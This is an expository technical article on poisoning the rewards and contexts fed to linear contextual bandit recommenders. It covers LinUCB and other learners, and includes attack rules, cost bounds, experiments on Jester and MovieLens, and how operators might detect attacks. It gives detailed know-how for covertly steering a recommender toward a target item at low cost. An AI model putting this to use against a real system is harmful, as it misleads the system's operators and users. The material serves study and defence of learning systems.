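# Reward and Context Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits

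## How linear contextual bandits learn, and what an attacker can change

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among K options (the arms). In each round it observes some information about the situation (the context), picks an arm and receives a reward for that arm. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. In a linear contextual bandit, the average reward is a linear function of the context, so the learner can estimate it by fitting a linear regression as the data come in. The learner cannot tell a genuine reward from a forged one. Anyone who can alter rewards or contexts before they reach the learner can therefore shift its estimates and, as a result, its later choices. Researchers call this a poisoning attack.

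### The learning loop and regret

News recommendation is the standard example. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presented LinUCB, which was designed for this problem and is the learner that most of the attacks target. When a user opens the front page, the site looks up a feature vector x for that user (the context), picks one article from the current pool, and records a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. It then adds the context, article and reward to its data and refits its model. In the test on Yahoo's front page, six numbers described each user. Five measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant 1. On logs of over 33 million events, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard context-free bandit, which ignores who the user is.

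The site gets click data only on the articles it shows. If an article happens to get few clicks at first, its estimated click rate will be too low, and if the site never shows it again, no new data will correct the estimate. So the learner must balance choosing the arm with the highest estimated reward against exploring, which means choosing an arm because there is little data on it.

Regret measures how well a learner strikes this balance. It is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm in every round, added up over the horizon T, the number of rounds played:

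R_T = Σ (mean reward of the best arm in round t − mean reward of the chosen arm in round t), for t = 1, …, T.

The best arm can differ from one user to the next. A no-regret learner is one whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, written R_T = o(T), so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For instance, if regret grows like √T, the learner loses about 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 units over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

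### One vector per arm, or one vector for all

"Linear" covers two models here. In the separate-parameter model, all arms share the same context x, and each arm a has its own unknown vector θ_a. The arm's mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ_a, x⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the shared-parameter model, each arm has its own feature vector x_a, and its mean reward is ⟨θ*, x_a⟩, where θ* is a single unknown vector shared by all arms. In both models, the learner observes the chosen arm's mean reward plus noise that averages to zero.

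*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on learners in the separate-parameter model. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) uses the shared-parameter model. The two models are hard to tell apart by the names used in the literature, because both are linear, stochastic and, in the ordinary sense, contextual.

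| | Separate-parameter model | Shared-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before the choice | one context x | one feature vector x_a per arm |
| Unknown | θ_1, …, θ_K | θ* |
| Mean reward of arm a | ⟨θ_a, x⟩ | ⟨θ*, x_a⟩ |
| Effect of one altered reward | moves the estimate for the chosen arm only | in general moves the estimates for all arms |
| Other names | disjoint model, linear contextual bandit | joint model, linear stochastic bandit |

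The row on altered rewards matters most for an attacker. Wang and colleagues stress that separate parameters isolate the damage, so a forged click on a sports article changes nothing in the model of a politics article. With a common θ*, the same click changes the predictions for every article with related features, possibly including the one the attacker wants to promote. Because of this coupling, an attacker cannot promote some arms in the shared-parameter model with only a little tampering.

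Mathematically, the separate-parameter model is still a special case of the shared one. Suppose there are K arms and d user features. Take a vector of length Kd, divide it into K blocks of length d, and for arm a write x into block a and zeros everywhere else. Then stack θ_1, …, θ_K into one long vector and call it θ*. With two arms and x = (0.8, 0.6), this gives

x_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and x_2 = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6).

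The zeros in x_1 cancel everything in θ* except θ_1, so ⟨θ*, x_1⟩ = ⟨θ_1, x⟩, and likewise for arm 2. *AdaLinUCB* (2019), which studies bandits whose exploration costs vary over time, uses this conversion to extend its analysis from the joint model to the disjoint one. The conversion multiplies the dimension by K. *PFN-TS* (2026), which builds a bandit learner on pretrained networks for tabular data, judges the block form less practical for that reason.

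The block vectors change in every round because x changes with the user. Wang and colleagues keep each arm's feature vector fixed over all rounds, so their setting contains the separate-parameter model only when every user has the same context, which limits how far their theorems transfer. The more general shared-parameter model, which allows new feature vectors in each round, contains all of the separate-parameter model. If the context is the constant 1, the block vectors become (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, and the model reduces to the ordinary context-free bandit, in which each arm has one fixed mean reward.

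### LinUCB

LinUCB fits rewards by ridge regression and picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The version with separate parameters remains in everyday use: *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) takes it as the learner to which it adds rewards predicted by a language model. For each arm a, the algorithm keeps a matrix and a vector, both summed over the earlier rounds s in which it chose that arm:

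V_a = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ

b_a = Σ r_s x_s

θ̂_a = V_a⁻¹ b_a

The design matrix V_a measures how much data the arm has in each direction of the feature space. The term λI, a positive constant times the identity matrix, distinguishes ridge regression from ordinary least squares. It makes V_a invertible before any data arrive and pulls the estimate θ̂_a slightly towards zero.

Around the estimate LinUCB keeps a confidence ellipsoid, the set of parameter vectors that are still plausible given the data:

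C_a = { θ : (θ − θ̂_a)ᵀ V_a (θ − θ̂_a) ≤ β_a² }.

The ellipsoid is thin in directions where the arm has plenty of data and long where it has little. Garcelon and colleagues use the radius

β_a = σ √( d log( (1 + L²(1 + n_a)/λ) / δ ) ) + S√λ,

where n_a counts the rounds in which the learner chose arm a, σ is the scale of the noise, L bounds the length of any context and S bounds the length of θ_a. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ_a lies inside the ellipsoid in every round.

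To get this guarantee, Li and colleagues used a fixed multiplier, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which they derived by treating an arm's past rewards as independent once the contexts are known. This assumption fails because a bandit learner picks its own data, so yesterday's rewards influence which users see the article today. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári identified this mistake in several earlier papers and proved a bound that holds however the past influences the learner's choices.

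The upper confidence bound of arm a is the highest mean reward that any vector in its ellipsoid assigns to the current context:

UCB_a(x) = max of ⟨θ, x⟩ over θ in C_a = ⟨θ̂_a, x⟩ + β_a √(xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x).

The second equality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. From the centre θ̂_a, the inner product with x rises fastest, relative to the shape of the ellipsoid, in the direction V_a⁻¹x, and the square-root term is the gain per unit of radius. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) shows that a bound on the ellipsoid is equivalent to a bound of this form on every prediction. LinUCB computes this value for each arm and chooses the arm with the largest. It can choose an arm because the arm's estimate is high or because the arm has little data. In the second case, choosing the arm adds data and shrinks the bonus.

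In the shared-parameter model, all arms share one design matrix V, one estimate θ̂ and one ellipsoid. V is the sum of z_s z_sᵀ over past rounds, where z_s is the feature vector of the arm chosen in round s. Arm a's bound is ⟨θ̂, x_a⟩ + β √(x_aᵀ V⁻¹ x_a). Changing the reward from round s by Δr moves the estimated reward of arm a by Δr · x_aᵀ V⁻¹ z_s. This shift is usually nonzero for general feature vectors, but with block vectors V splits into the separate matrices V_1, …, V_K, and the shift is zero whenever a is not the arm chosen in round s.

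LinUCB-type learners have low regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a bound of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. For a finite number of arms, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a bound of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, for a related algorithm, and shows that no learner can do better than √(dT) in general. If the best arm always beats the runner-up by a fixed gap, the Abbasi-Yadkori bound improves to roughly log² T divided by the gap. An attacker benefits from all of these guarantees, as the success criterion below shows.

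### One round in numbers

Suppose a site has two articles and records two user features, interest in sport and interest in politics. Let λ and both radii equal 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The site has shown article 1 three times to pure sports readers, with context (1, 0), and got rewards 1, 1 and 0. It has shown article 2 once, to a pure politics reader with context (0, 1), who clicked. Now a user arrives with context x = (0.8, 0.6).

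| | Article 1 | Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of V_a (other entries 0) | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| b_a | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| θ̂_a | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Estimated reward for x | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Bonus | √0.52 ≈ 0.72 | √0.82 ≈ 0.91 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.12 | 1.21 |

LinUCB shows article 2, although its estimated reward is lower, because the site has less data on it. If the user clicks, b_2 becomes (0.8, 1.6) and the new estimate is about (0.31, 0.62). If the same user came back, article 2 would have an estimated reward of 0.62 and an upper confidence bound of 1.29, so the site would show it again.

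Suppose an attacker changes the click to a 0 before the site records it. The vector b_2 stays at (0, 1), the estimate becomes about (−0.13, 0.45), and the returning user's bound for article 2 is 0.84. The bound for article 1 is still 1.12, so the algorithm chooses article 1. Changing one reward by 1 has reversed the next decision for this user. The bonus after the update is 0.67 with or without the attack, because rewards enter b_a but not V_a. An attacker who alters rewards can therefore move the centre of an ellipsoid but cannot directly change its shape. Altering a context changes both, because contexts enter both b_a and V_a.

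Two other learners appear in the attack literature. Linear Thompson sampling draws a random parameter vector from a normal distribution centred on the ridge estimate, with covariance proportional to V⁻¹, and chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward under that draw. Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* that its regret in the shared-parameter model is at most of order d^(3/2) √T, up to logarithmic factors. The ε-greedy learner chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward with probability 1 − ε, and a random arm with probability ε. Designers typically shrink ε in proportion to 1/t, so that random choices become rare.

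### What the attacker sees and when it acts

The attacker wants the learner to choose a target arm, or any arm from a target set, in almost every round. For example, a seller might want more exposure for a product, or a political group might want certain readers to see certain articles. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that large systems choose arms, collect rewards and update the model in separate components, so an attacker could interfere where data pass between them.

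With both kinds of interference included, a round runs as follows.

1. A user arrives with a true context x_t.
2. An attacker on contexts may replace it with x̃_t.
3. The learner chooses an arm a_t using the context it receives.
4. The environment generates a reward r_t from the true context and the chosen arm.
5. An attacker on rewards, who has seen a_t and r_t, may replace the reward with r̃_t.
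6. The learner updates its estimates with the context and reward it received.

The papers study one kind of interference at a time. An attacker who changes rewards has a large advantage because it acts after the learner has chosen an arm, so it can do nothing in rounds when the learner already picks the target. An attacker who changes contexts must act before the choice, so to save effort it has to predict what the learner would do with the honest context. It also can't control the reward, which still depends on the real user, so it can only make the learner attach a genuine reward to a false description of that user. Garcelon and colleagues give the example of malware that rewrites the browsing history on a user's computer, which the recommender then reads as that user's interests.

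Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the learner and about the environment. A white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and can reproduce its calculations, including its next choice of arm. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically relies only on the learner having low regret. The context attack on LinUCB by Garcelon and colleagues requires white-box access, whereas one of their reward attacks works on any no-regret learner. An "oracle" attacker knows the environment's true parameters θ_a or θ*, which is unrealistic but useful for finding out what is possible at all. A more realistic attacker starts with roughly what the learner knows, such as the noise level and a bound on the size of contexts, and has to estimate the rest from the same rounds as the learner.

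Related work makes different assumptions about the attacker. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018), the attacker can edit a day's logged rewards before a nightly update, and in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), it can change the chosen action. Much of the work on robust learners assumes a weaker attacker that must commit to its changes before the learner chooses an action.

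### Cost and success

The attack cost is the total size of the changes over all T rounds. It is Σ |r_t − r̃_t| for rewards and Σ ‖x_t − x̃_t‖ for contexts, where ‖x_t − x̃_t‖ is the Euclidean distance between the true and the false context. An attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target in all but o(T) rounds and the attack cost is also o(T).

Without the condition on cost, the question would be trivial, because an attacker who can make a fixed amount of change in every round can overwrite every reward and make any arm look best. Garcelon and colleagues add an economic reason for the condition. Rewards are bounded in their setting, so the learner's loss is at most proportional to T, and an attack whose cost also grows in proportion to T may cost more than the loss it inflicts. With a sublinear cost, the average cost per round goes to zero while the learner keeps choosing the target.

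This rules out the most obvious strategy, raising the target's reward. Suppose the target has a mean reward of 0.3, its only rival has 0.5, and the attacker wants the target to lead by 0.2. The attacker can add 0.4 to the target's rewards or subtract 0.4 from the rival's. Suppose the learner then chooses the target in 999,000 of a million rounds either way. Raising the target's reward means a change of 0.4 in each of those rounds, or 399,600 in total. Lowering the rival's means a change of 0.4 in only the other 1,000 rounds, or 400 in total. Jun and colleagues make the general point that a successful attack gets the learner to choose the target nearly T times, so an attack that changes the reward each time must make a total change linear in T.

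A learner with low regret limits how many rewards the attacker has to change. Suppose the altered rewards follow a consistent problem in which the target arm's expected reward is at least Δ higher than any other arm's. Each choice of another arm then adds at least Δ to the learner's regret R_T in the altered problem, so the learner makes at most R_T/Δ such choices. For a no-regret learner, this number is o(T), and if each change has bounded size, the total change is also o(T). If the target is worse than the best arm by a fixed amount under the true rewards, the learner's regret on those rewards grows linearly in T.

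The criterion describes only what happens as T grows, so it allows costs that are large in practice. For example, a cost of T^0.9 is sublinear but reaches about 250,000 at a million rounds. The criterion also does not require the attack to go unnoticed by the system's operator.

The idea of lowering the rewards of every arm except the target comes from work on context-free bandits. In 2018, Jun and colleagues used it to attack ε-greedy and UCB, the context-free forerunner of LinUCB, without knowing the arms' mean rewards. The total change they made to the rewards grew only logarithmically with T. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) extended the attack to every learner with sublinear regret, again with a logarithmic total change and without knowing the learner's algorithm. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*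 (2020) gave the first lower bound on the total change needed to attack UCB, and an attack that matches it up to log log T factors. In all three papers, each arm has its own mean, so lowering one arm's rewards doesn't change the estimate for the target. This remains true in the separate-parameter model but generally not in the shared-parameter model.

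## Poisoning rewards when each arm has its own parameter

In the separate-parameter model, an attacker who controls rewards can promote any arm that earns a positive average reward from every user. The attacker does this by making all the other arms look worthless. Garcelon and colleagues call the attack Contextual ACE, after ACE (Adaptive attack by Constant Estimation), Liu and Shroff's context-free attack. It is still the standard example of this kind of attack. The overview of bandit attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists only this work and Ma and colleagues' 2018 attack on logged data as examples of reward poisoning of linear contextual bandits.

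### Replacing rewards with noise

In each round the attacker sees the context, the chosen arm and the reward. If the learner chose the target, the attacker passes the reward on unchanged. If the learner chose any other arm, the attacker discards the reward and substitutes random noise:

r̃_t = r_t if a_t is the target, and r̃_t = η′_t otherwise.

The attacker draws η′_t independently each time, with mean zero and the same scale σ as the real noise. It must know σ, but it does not estimate any θ_a or need to know which algorithm the learner runs.

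The altered rewards still fit the learner's model exactly. An arm with θ_a = 0 would produce a mean reward of zero in every context, so the learner faces an ordinary linear bandit in which the target keeps its true vector and every other arm has the zero vector. The problem is also stationary, meaning that each arm's mean reward in a given context stays the same from the first round to the last. The target is now the best arm for every user, including those who would truly prefer something else. (With a common parameter, forged zeros on the other arms would generally drag down the target's estimate too, and the attack can fail.)

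The simplest attack forces the reward of non-target arms down to its minimum. If rewards are clicks on articles, the attacker erases every click on articles other than the target. Garcelon and colleagues describe their noise as a soft version of this attack.

### From regret to cost

By the counting argument from the previous section, the number N of rounds in which the learner chooses another arm satisfies

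N ≤ R̃_T / Δ.

Here R̃_T is the learner's regret on the altered rewards. The other arms now have mean zero, so the gap Δ is the target's lowest mean reward over all contexts. For a no-regret learner, N is therefore o(T).

In each attacked round, the attacker replaces the genuine reward ⟨θ_a, x⟩ + η with η′, which changes it by at most ⟨θ_a, x⟩ + |η| + |η′|. Mean rewards are at most 1 in this setting, and noise of scale σ has an average absolute value of at most σ, so the expected change is at most 1 + 2σ. The expected total cost is therefore at most (1 + 2σ)E[N], which is also o(T). Garcelon and colleagues' proof for this attack omits the two noise terms, although their later proof for another type of learner includes them. The omission changes the constant but not the growth rate.

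Suppose the learner's expected regret over a million rounds is at most 500, and the target's mean reward is never below 0.2. On average, the learner then chooses a non-target arm at most 500/0.2 = 2,500 times, and so chooses the target in at least 99.75% of rounds. With σ = 0.1, the expected attack cost is at most 1.2 × 2,500 = 3,000, or 0.003 per round.

Better learners can therefore be attacked with less corruption of the rewards. Halving the regret bound also halves the bound on the total corruption the attacker needs.

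By this bound, pushing the other arms all the way to zero often requires no more total change to the rewards than stopping just below the target, because a wider lead ends the learner's exploration sooner. Suppose the target has mean 0.3 and a rival has mean 0.5. The "oracle" attack of Jun and colleagues, which assumes knowledge of the true means, subtracts 0.3 from the rival's reward each time to give the target a lead of 0.1. A regret bound of 500 then allows 5,000 such rounds, for a total change of 1,500. Contextual ACE changes the reward by 0.5 on average, plus up to 0.2 for noise, and gives the target a lead of 0.3. The same regret bound then allows at most 1,667 such rounds, for a total change of about 1,170.

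### Which gap belongs in the bound

The published paper allows a set of target arms, and there its definition of the gap does not match the argument. Garcelon and colleagues define it as the smallest difference, over contexts, between the best target arm and the second-best target arm. But the attacker doesn't mind which target arm the learner picks. What matters is how far the best target arm stands above the forged arms, whose mean is zero. The relevant gap is

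Δ = min over x of ( max over target arms a of ⟨θ_a, x⟩ ).

According to the sentence that introduces their formula, the target arms' value must be strictly positive in every context, which fits this gap but not the printed one. An earlier version of the paper, with a single target arm, also uses the target's own mean reward.

Since mean rewards are positive, the printed gap is never larger than the relevant one, so it can give a much weaker bound than necessary. If two target arms have mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.49 in every context, the printed gap is 0.01 and the relevant one is 0.50, so the general bound on off-target choices is 50 times too high. If the two arms tie in some context, the printed gap is zero and the bound is useless, although the attack works as well as before.

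### The bound for LinUCB

For LinUCB one can count off-target choices directly. Suppose LinUCB chooses a non-target arm a in context x. Then a's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the target's. With high probability, the target's bound is at least its true mean reward, and so at least Δ. The forged rewards have the zero vector as their true parameter, so the zero vector lies in a's ellipsoid. The estimated reward of a is therefore no larger than its bonus, and its upper confidence bound is at most twice its bonus:

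Δ ≤ 2β_a √(xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x).

Square both sides and add up over the n_a rounds in which LinUCB chose a. A standard lemma from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bounds the sum of the xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x terms by 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)), provided λ ≥ L². So

n_a ≤ 8 β_a² d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)) / Δ².

The squared radius β_a² grows at most like d log T, so the bound on off-target choices is of order d² log² T / Δ² per arm. One factor of log T comes from the radius and the other from the sum.

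Garcelon and colleagues print a bound with the same growth in T:

N ≤ (64 K σ² λ S² / Δ²) · ( d log( (λ + TL²/d) / δ² ) )².

They nonetheless claim in their abstract that the attack cost grows like log T. The difference matters over long horizons because log² T quadruples between ten thousand and a hundred million rounds, while log T only doubles.

The log² T rate in the printed bound is sound, but the constant is doubtful. It multiplies σ² by λS², so the bound would be zero with noiseless rewards, even though LinUCB would still have to try other arms before rejecting them. The derivation above instead adds the noise and regularisation terms in β_a. The paper cites an appendix for its own derivation, but that appendix contains only pseudocode for the learners.

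### Floors, caps and late starts

Contextual ACE depends on every mean reward being greater than 0 and at most 1. Because the target's mean reward is always positive, the attacker can make the other arms look worse by replacing their rewards with ones that average zero. If the target's mean reward were negative for some users, the forged arms would look better than the target for those users, and the attack would fail on them. The upper limit bounds how much the attacker has to change the reward in each attacked round.

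NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Garcelon and colleagues objected to this assumption. One asked whether the attack still works if the attacker knows no lower limit on rewards, since earlier attacks on context-free bandits had not needed one. Another pointed out that positive rewards restrict the contexts, because every context must have a positive inner product with every θ_a. This reviewer also doubted that the analysis extends to a nonzero minimum. A constant mean reward of, say, 2 is generally not a linear function of x, so forged rewards at that level might not fit the learner's model. They would fit if one feature is always 1, as in the Yahoo test of LinUCB. After the authors replied, the reviewer agreed that bounded rewards seem hard to avoid when the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm.

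A limit on how much the attacker can change a reward in one round is harder to overcome. For context-free bandits whose learner has logarithmic regret, Jun and colleagues prove that subtracting a constant A from every non-target reward succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap in mean reward between another arm and the target. If another arm earns 0.5 on average and the target earns 0.3, an attacker limited to changes of 0.1 can lower the other arm's average only to 0.4, so the learner keeps choosing it.

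The proof also assumes that the attacker is present from the first round. Suppose a learner has already collected 90,000 unaltered rewards averaging 0.5 for some arm, and the target arm averages 0.3. Ignoring contexts, the attacker would need 60,000 forged zeros to lower the first arm's average to 0.3. Garcelon and colleagues have a separate attack for a learner that has been running for a while and updates in batches. The attacker rewrites (K − 1)d entries in a single batch, giving them zero rewards and very long context vectors. LinUCB then chooses the target in every later round with high probability. The attack cost grows only like √T, but the constants are very large. With ten arms, 30 features and a million rounds, the forged contexts must be over 9,000 times as long as the longest unaltered one, and the total attack cost exceeds two million.

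### Subtracting a confidence-based amount

Two other rules keep the genuine reward and subtract an amount that depends on what the attacker has learned so far. The attacker computes its own confidence ellipsoids from the true rewards, which it sees before altering them. Write U_a(x) for the highest mean reward that arm a's ellipsoid allows in context x, and L_†(x) for the lowest that the target's ellipsoid allows. (With several targets, L_† is the lowest value over all of them.)

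The capped rule adapts Liu and Shroff's ACE to contexts. When the learner chooses a non-target arm a, the attacker reports

r̃ = r + max(−1, min(0, C)), where C = (1 − γ) L_†(x) − U_a(x).

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target's mean reward should exceed that of any other arm. If the ellipsoids contain the true vectors, then U_a(x) is at least a's true mean and L_†(x) is at most the target's, so adding C makes a's mean at most (1 − γ) times the target's. If C is positive, a's mean is already low enough and the attacker changes nothing. If C is below −1, the attacker subtracts 1, which brings any mean reward to zero or lower. In every case, the target's mean exceeds a's by at least γ times the target's mean.

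Under this rule, an arm's average altered reward changes over time, even for the same user. For example, consider the case when γ = 0.5, a rival's true mean is 0.5 and the target's is 0.3. At the start, the ellipsoids are wide, so the attacker subtracts the full 1 and the rival's mean becomes −0.5. Later, when U_a = 0.65 and L_† = 0.25, the attacker subtracts 0.525 and the mean is −0.025. Once the ellipsoids have shrunk to almost nothing, the attacker subtracts 0.35 and the mean settles at 0.15.

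The general proof no longer applies, because regret theorems for stochastic bandits assume that an arm's mean reward in a given context is fixed, and under the capped rule it drifts. The attack can then fail against some no-regret learners. For example, a learner could run LinUCB alongside a test for drifting rewards, and choose arms at random permanently once the test fires. On stationary problems the test almost never fires, so this is still a no-regret learner. Under the capped rule the test could fire, and the learner would then choose the target only one time in K. Garcelon and colleagues raise the same objection to Liu and Shroff's original attack, whose altered rewards also drift.

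When the attacker knows that the learner is LinUCB, a proof can do without the regret theorem. The third rule, which Garcelon and colleagues designed for LinUCB alone, is

r̃ = r + L_†(x) − U_a(x).

The attack has no cap and needs no known lower bound on rewards, so it works even when rewards are unbounded. It leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged, so that arm's upper confidence bound stays above its true mean with high probability. For each other arm, LinUCB's upper confidence bound is an explicit function of the altered rewards, so one can calculate how much each altered reward lowers the bound and count how many times LinUCB can choose that arm again.

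In Jun and colleagues' proof for context-free UCB, each time the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward enough to bring the arm's average below the target's by a margin Δ₀ plus an allowance for estimation error. UCB returns to the arm only when the arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t / n) in round t after n choices, makes up for that margin. This limits the arm to about 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² choices over T rounds, or 126 choices when Δ₀ = σ and T is one million. The limit holds whether or not the rewards drift.

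Garcelon and colleagues state that their rule for LinUCB has a total cost of order log T, but they give no proof. A proof would need a more delicate argument than Jun and colleagues', because the rule has no fixed margin. As the confidence ellipsoids shrink, the altered arm's mean approaches the target arm's, so a bound that divides by the gap between them becomes useless.

Some learners have regret guarantees that hold for any sequence of rewards, so drift doesn't prevent attacks on them. One is Exp4, which picks arms by combining the advice of N experts and whose regret is measured against the best expert. Garcelon and colleagues prove that both the noise rule and the capped rule succeed against such a learner if at least one expert recommends the target in all but o(T) rounds. For context-free bandits, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives a successful attack on any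 such no-regret learner, and proves that no attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm can make the attack cost grow more slowly.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Garcelon and colleagues tested the noise rule and the capped rule on four learners, with a million rounds and 40 random problems each. The synthetic problems had 10 arms, 30 features and 10 possible contexts. The other problems came from two sets of real ratings, Jester (40 jokes rated by 19,181 users) and MovieLens (3,794 films and 162,539 users). The noise was small throughout (σ = 0.1). They set γ to 0.22 on the synthetic problems and 0.5 on the others.

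The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each learner chose the target. The three figures in each cell are for no attack, the noise rule and the capped rule.

| Learner | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 8.7 / 99.6 / 99.6 | 2.4 / 86.2 / 92.1 | 2.5 / 93.2 / 94.5 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 9.2 / 97.8 / 99.9 | 2.3 / 78.5 / 97.7 | 3.0 / 84.6 / 99.0 |
| ε-greedy | 11.1 / 99.98 / 99.98 | 2.2 / 99.96 / 99.98 | 0.3 / 99.93 / 99.98 |
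| Exp4 | 9.4 / 99.4 / 99.3 | 2.9 / 98.8 / 98.9 | 1.8 / 93.4 / 93.6 |

On the synthetic problems, LinUCB chose the target about 87,000 times without an attack and about 996,000 times under either rule. The noise rule left roughly 4,400 off-target choices. With these settings, the printed LinUCB bound is at least 220,000 for any gap, and it exceeds a million if the gap is less than about half of S. The theory gives the growth rate of off-target choices but is of no use for predicting their actual number.

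The weakest result is for linear Thompson sampling on Jester under the noise rule, where the learner chose the target in 78.5% of rounds. The attacker had to corrupt the reward in each of the other 215,000 rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only what happens as T grows, but a million rounds were not enough here for corruptions to become rare. A likely reason is a small gap between the target's mean reward and the forged rewards. The researchers rescaled Jester's mean rewards to run from 0 to 1, so the target's mean reward may be close to zero for some users, and for them a forged arm looks almost as good.

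The capped rule did better than the noise rule on Jester for every learner, even though it has no general proof. This is probably because of the early rounds, when the ellipsoids are wide. The capped rule then subtracts up to 1 and pushes the altered rewards well below zero, so the learner stops choosing the other arms sooner. On synthetic data, the choice of γ mattered little unless γ was close to zero. In that case the target's lead vanished, and the learner chose the target much less often.

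The tests on real data sets are less realistic than they sound. In MovieLens, for instance, the researchers fitted user and film vectors to the ratings. They then used the inner product of these vectors plus Gaussian noise as the reward, instead of the user's actual rating, so the linear model holds exactly.

### What an operator could notice

The noise rule is hard to detect from the learner's data alone. If the attack runs from the first round, an arm's forged rewards look the same throughout and satisfy every assumption the learner makes about noise. Garcelon and colleagues conclude that the attack is hardly detectable without prior knowledge of the problem.

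But operators usually have some prior knowledge. If 5% of readers normally click on an article, the chance that 200 in a row ignore it is about 1 in 28,000, so an attacker who erases every click will stand out quickly. Zero-mean noise is also recognizable, because about half of the forged rewards are negative if the noise is symmetric, and no arm except the target shows any difference between users. Garcelon and colleagues accept that very low rewards would reveal the attack in some applications but consider them plausible in advertising, where clicks are rare. They suggest that a learner with older data on each arm should compare the arm's past and current average rewards.

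Attacks with drifting rewards are easier to detect. For context-free bandits, *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows that a homogeneity test, which checks whether one arm's rewards all come from the same distribution, easily detects existing attacks on UCB and ε-greedy. For example, the attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues leaves each arm's first reward unchanged, then makes a large cut to lower the average, followed by smaller cuts to keep it low. The capped rule also makes large cuts early and smaller ones later.

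With contexts, the test needs more care because an arm's average reward also changes when the mix of users changes. An operator would have to compare rewards for similar users or check whether the fitted model's errors shift over time. Neither check would expose a noise-rule attack that began before the operator started keeping records.

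## Which arms can be promoted when all arms share one parameter

In the shared-parameter model, forging the rewards of one arm also changes the learner's predictions for other arms, which can make a target arm impossible to promote. Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens for arms whose feature vectors stay the same in every round. Their condition depends on those vectors and on the target's true mean reward ρ = ⟨θ*, x_†⟩, where x_† is the target's feature vector. Below, the other arms are called its rivals.

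### Three arms and an unreachable target

The main example has three arms, two features and θ* = (1, 1). The target is arm 1.

| Arm | Feature vector | True mean reward | Predicted reward if the estimate is (α, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + α |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − α |

Under a successful attack, the learner chooses arm 1 in nearly all T rounds. Because the attack cost must be sublinear, the learner's data on arm 1 are almost entirely genuine, with rewards averaging close to 1. The predicted reward of arm 1 is the second coordinate of the estimate, which must therefore settle close to 1. The attacker can influence only the first coordinate, α.

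The attack still fails, because the predicted rewards of arms 2 and 3 average 2 for every α. At least one of them is therefore at least 2, twice the target's predicted reward, and LinUCB will rank that arm above the target.

Without arm 3, the attacker can easily promote arm 1 by setting α = −2 and forging rewards that fit θ = (−2, 1). The mean reward of arm 2 drops from 3 to 0, while that of arm 1 stays at 1. If the learner's regret on these rewards is at most 500 over a million rounds, it chooses arm 2 at most 500 times, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 1,500 in total. Arm 3 blocks this attack, even though it is no better than the target, because any α that makes arm 2 look worse than the target also makes arm 3 look better than the target.

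### The quadratic program

The general question is whether some parameter vector θ̃ makes the target look best without changing the target's own reward. Wang and colleagues turn it into an optimization problem: choose θ̃ and ε to make ε as large as possible, subject to

ρ ≥ ε + ⟨θ̃, x_a⟩ for every rival a,

⟨θ̃, x_†⟩ = ρ,

‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1.

The first constraint requires the target to lead every other arm by at least ε. The second requires the target's mean reward under θ̃ to equal its true mean, so the attacker never has to change the rewards of the target, which the learner will choose almost all the time. The third keeps the forged rewards on the same scale as the genuine ones. Wang and colleagues assume that θ* and all feature vectors have length at most 1, so this constraint also keeps θ̃ within the range that the learner's regret guarantee covers.

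The largest achievable ε is the attackability index ε*. Wang and colleagues prove that a sublinear attack can promote the target if and only if ε* > 0. They call the problem of finding ε* a convex quadratic program because its length constraint is quadratic, and standard solvers handle it quickly.

The vector θ̃ is the sum of two parts. One is the projection of θ* onto the target's direction, (ρ/‖x_†‖²) x_†, which the second constraint fixes. The other is orthogonal to x_†, and the attacker can choose it freely up to the length bound. In the example, the fixed part is (0, 1) and the free part is (α, 0). The best choice is α = 0, which gives both rivals a reward of 2 and the target a reward of 1, so ε* = −1.

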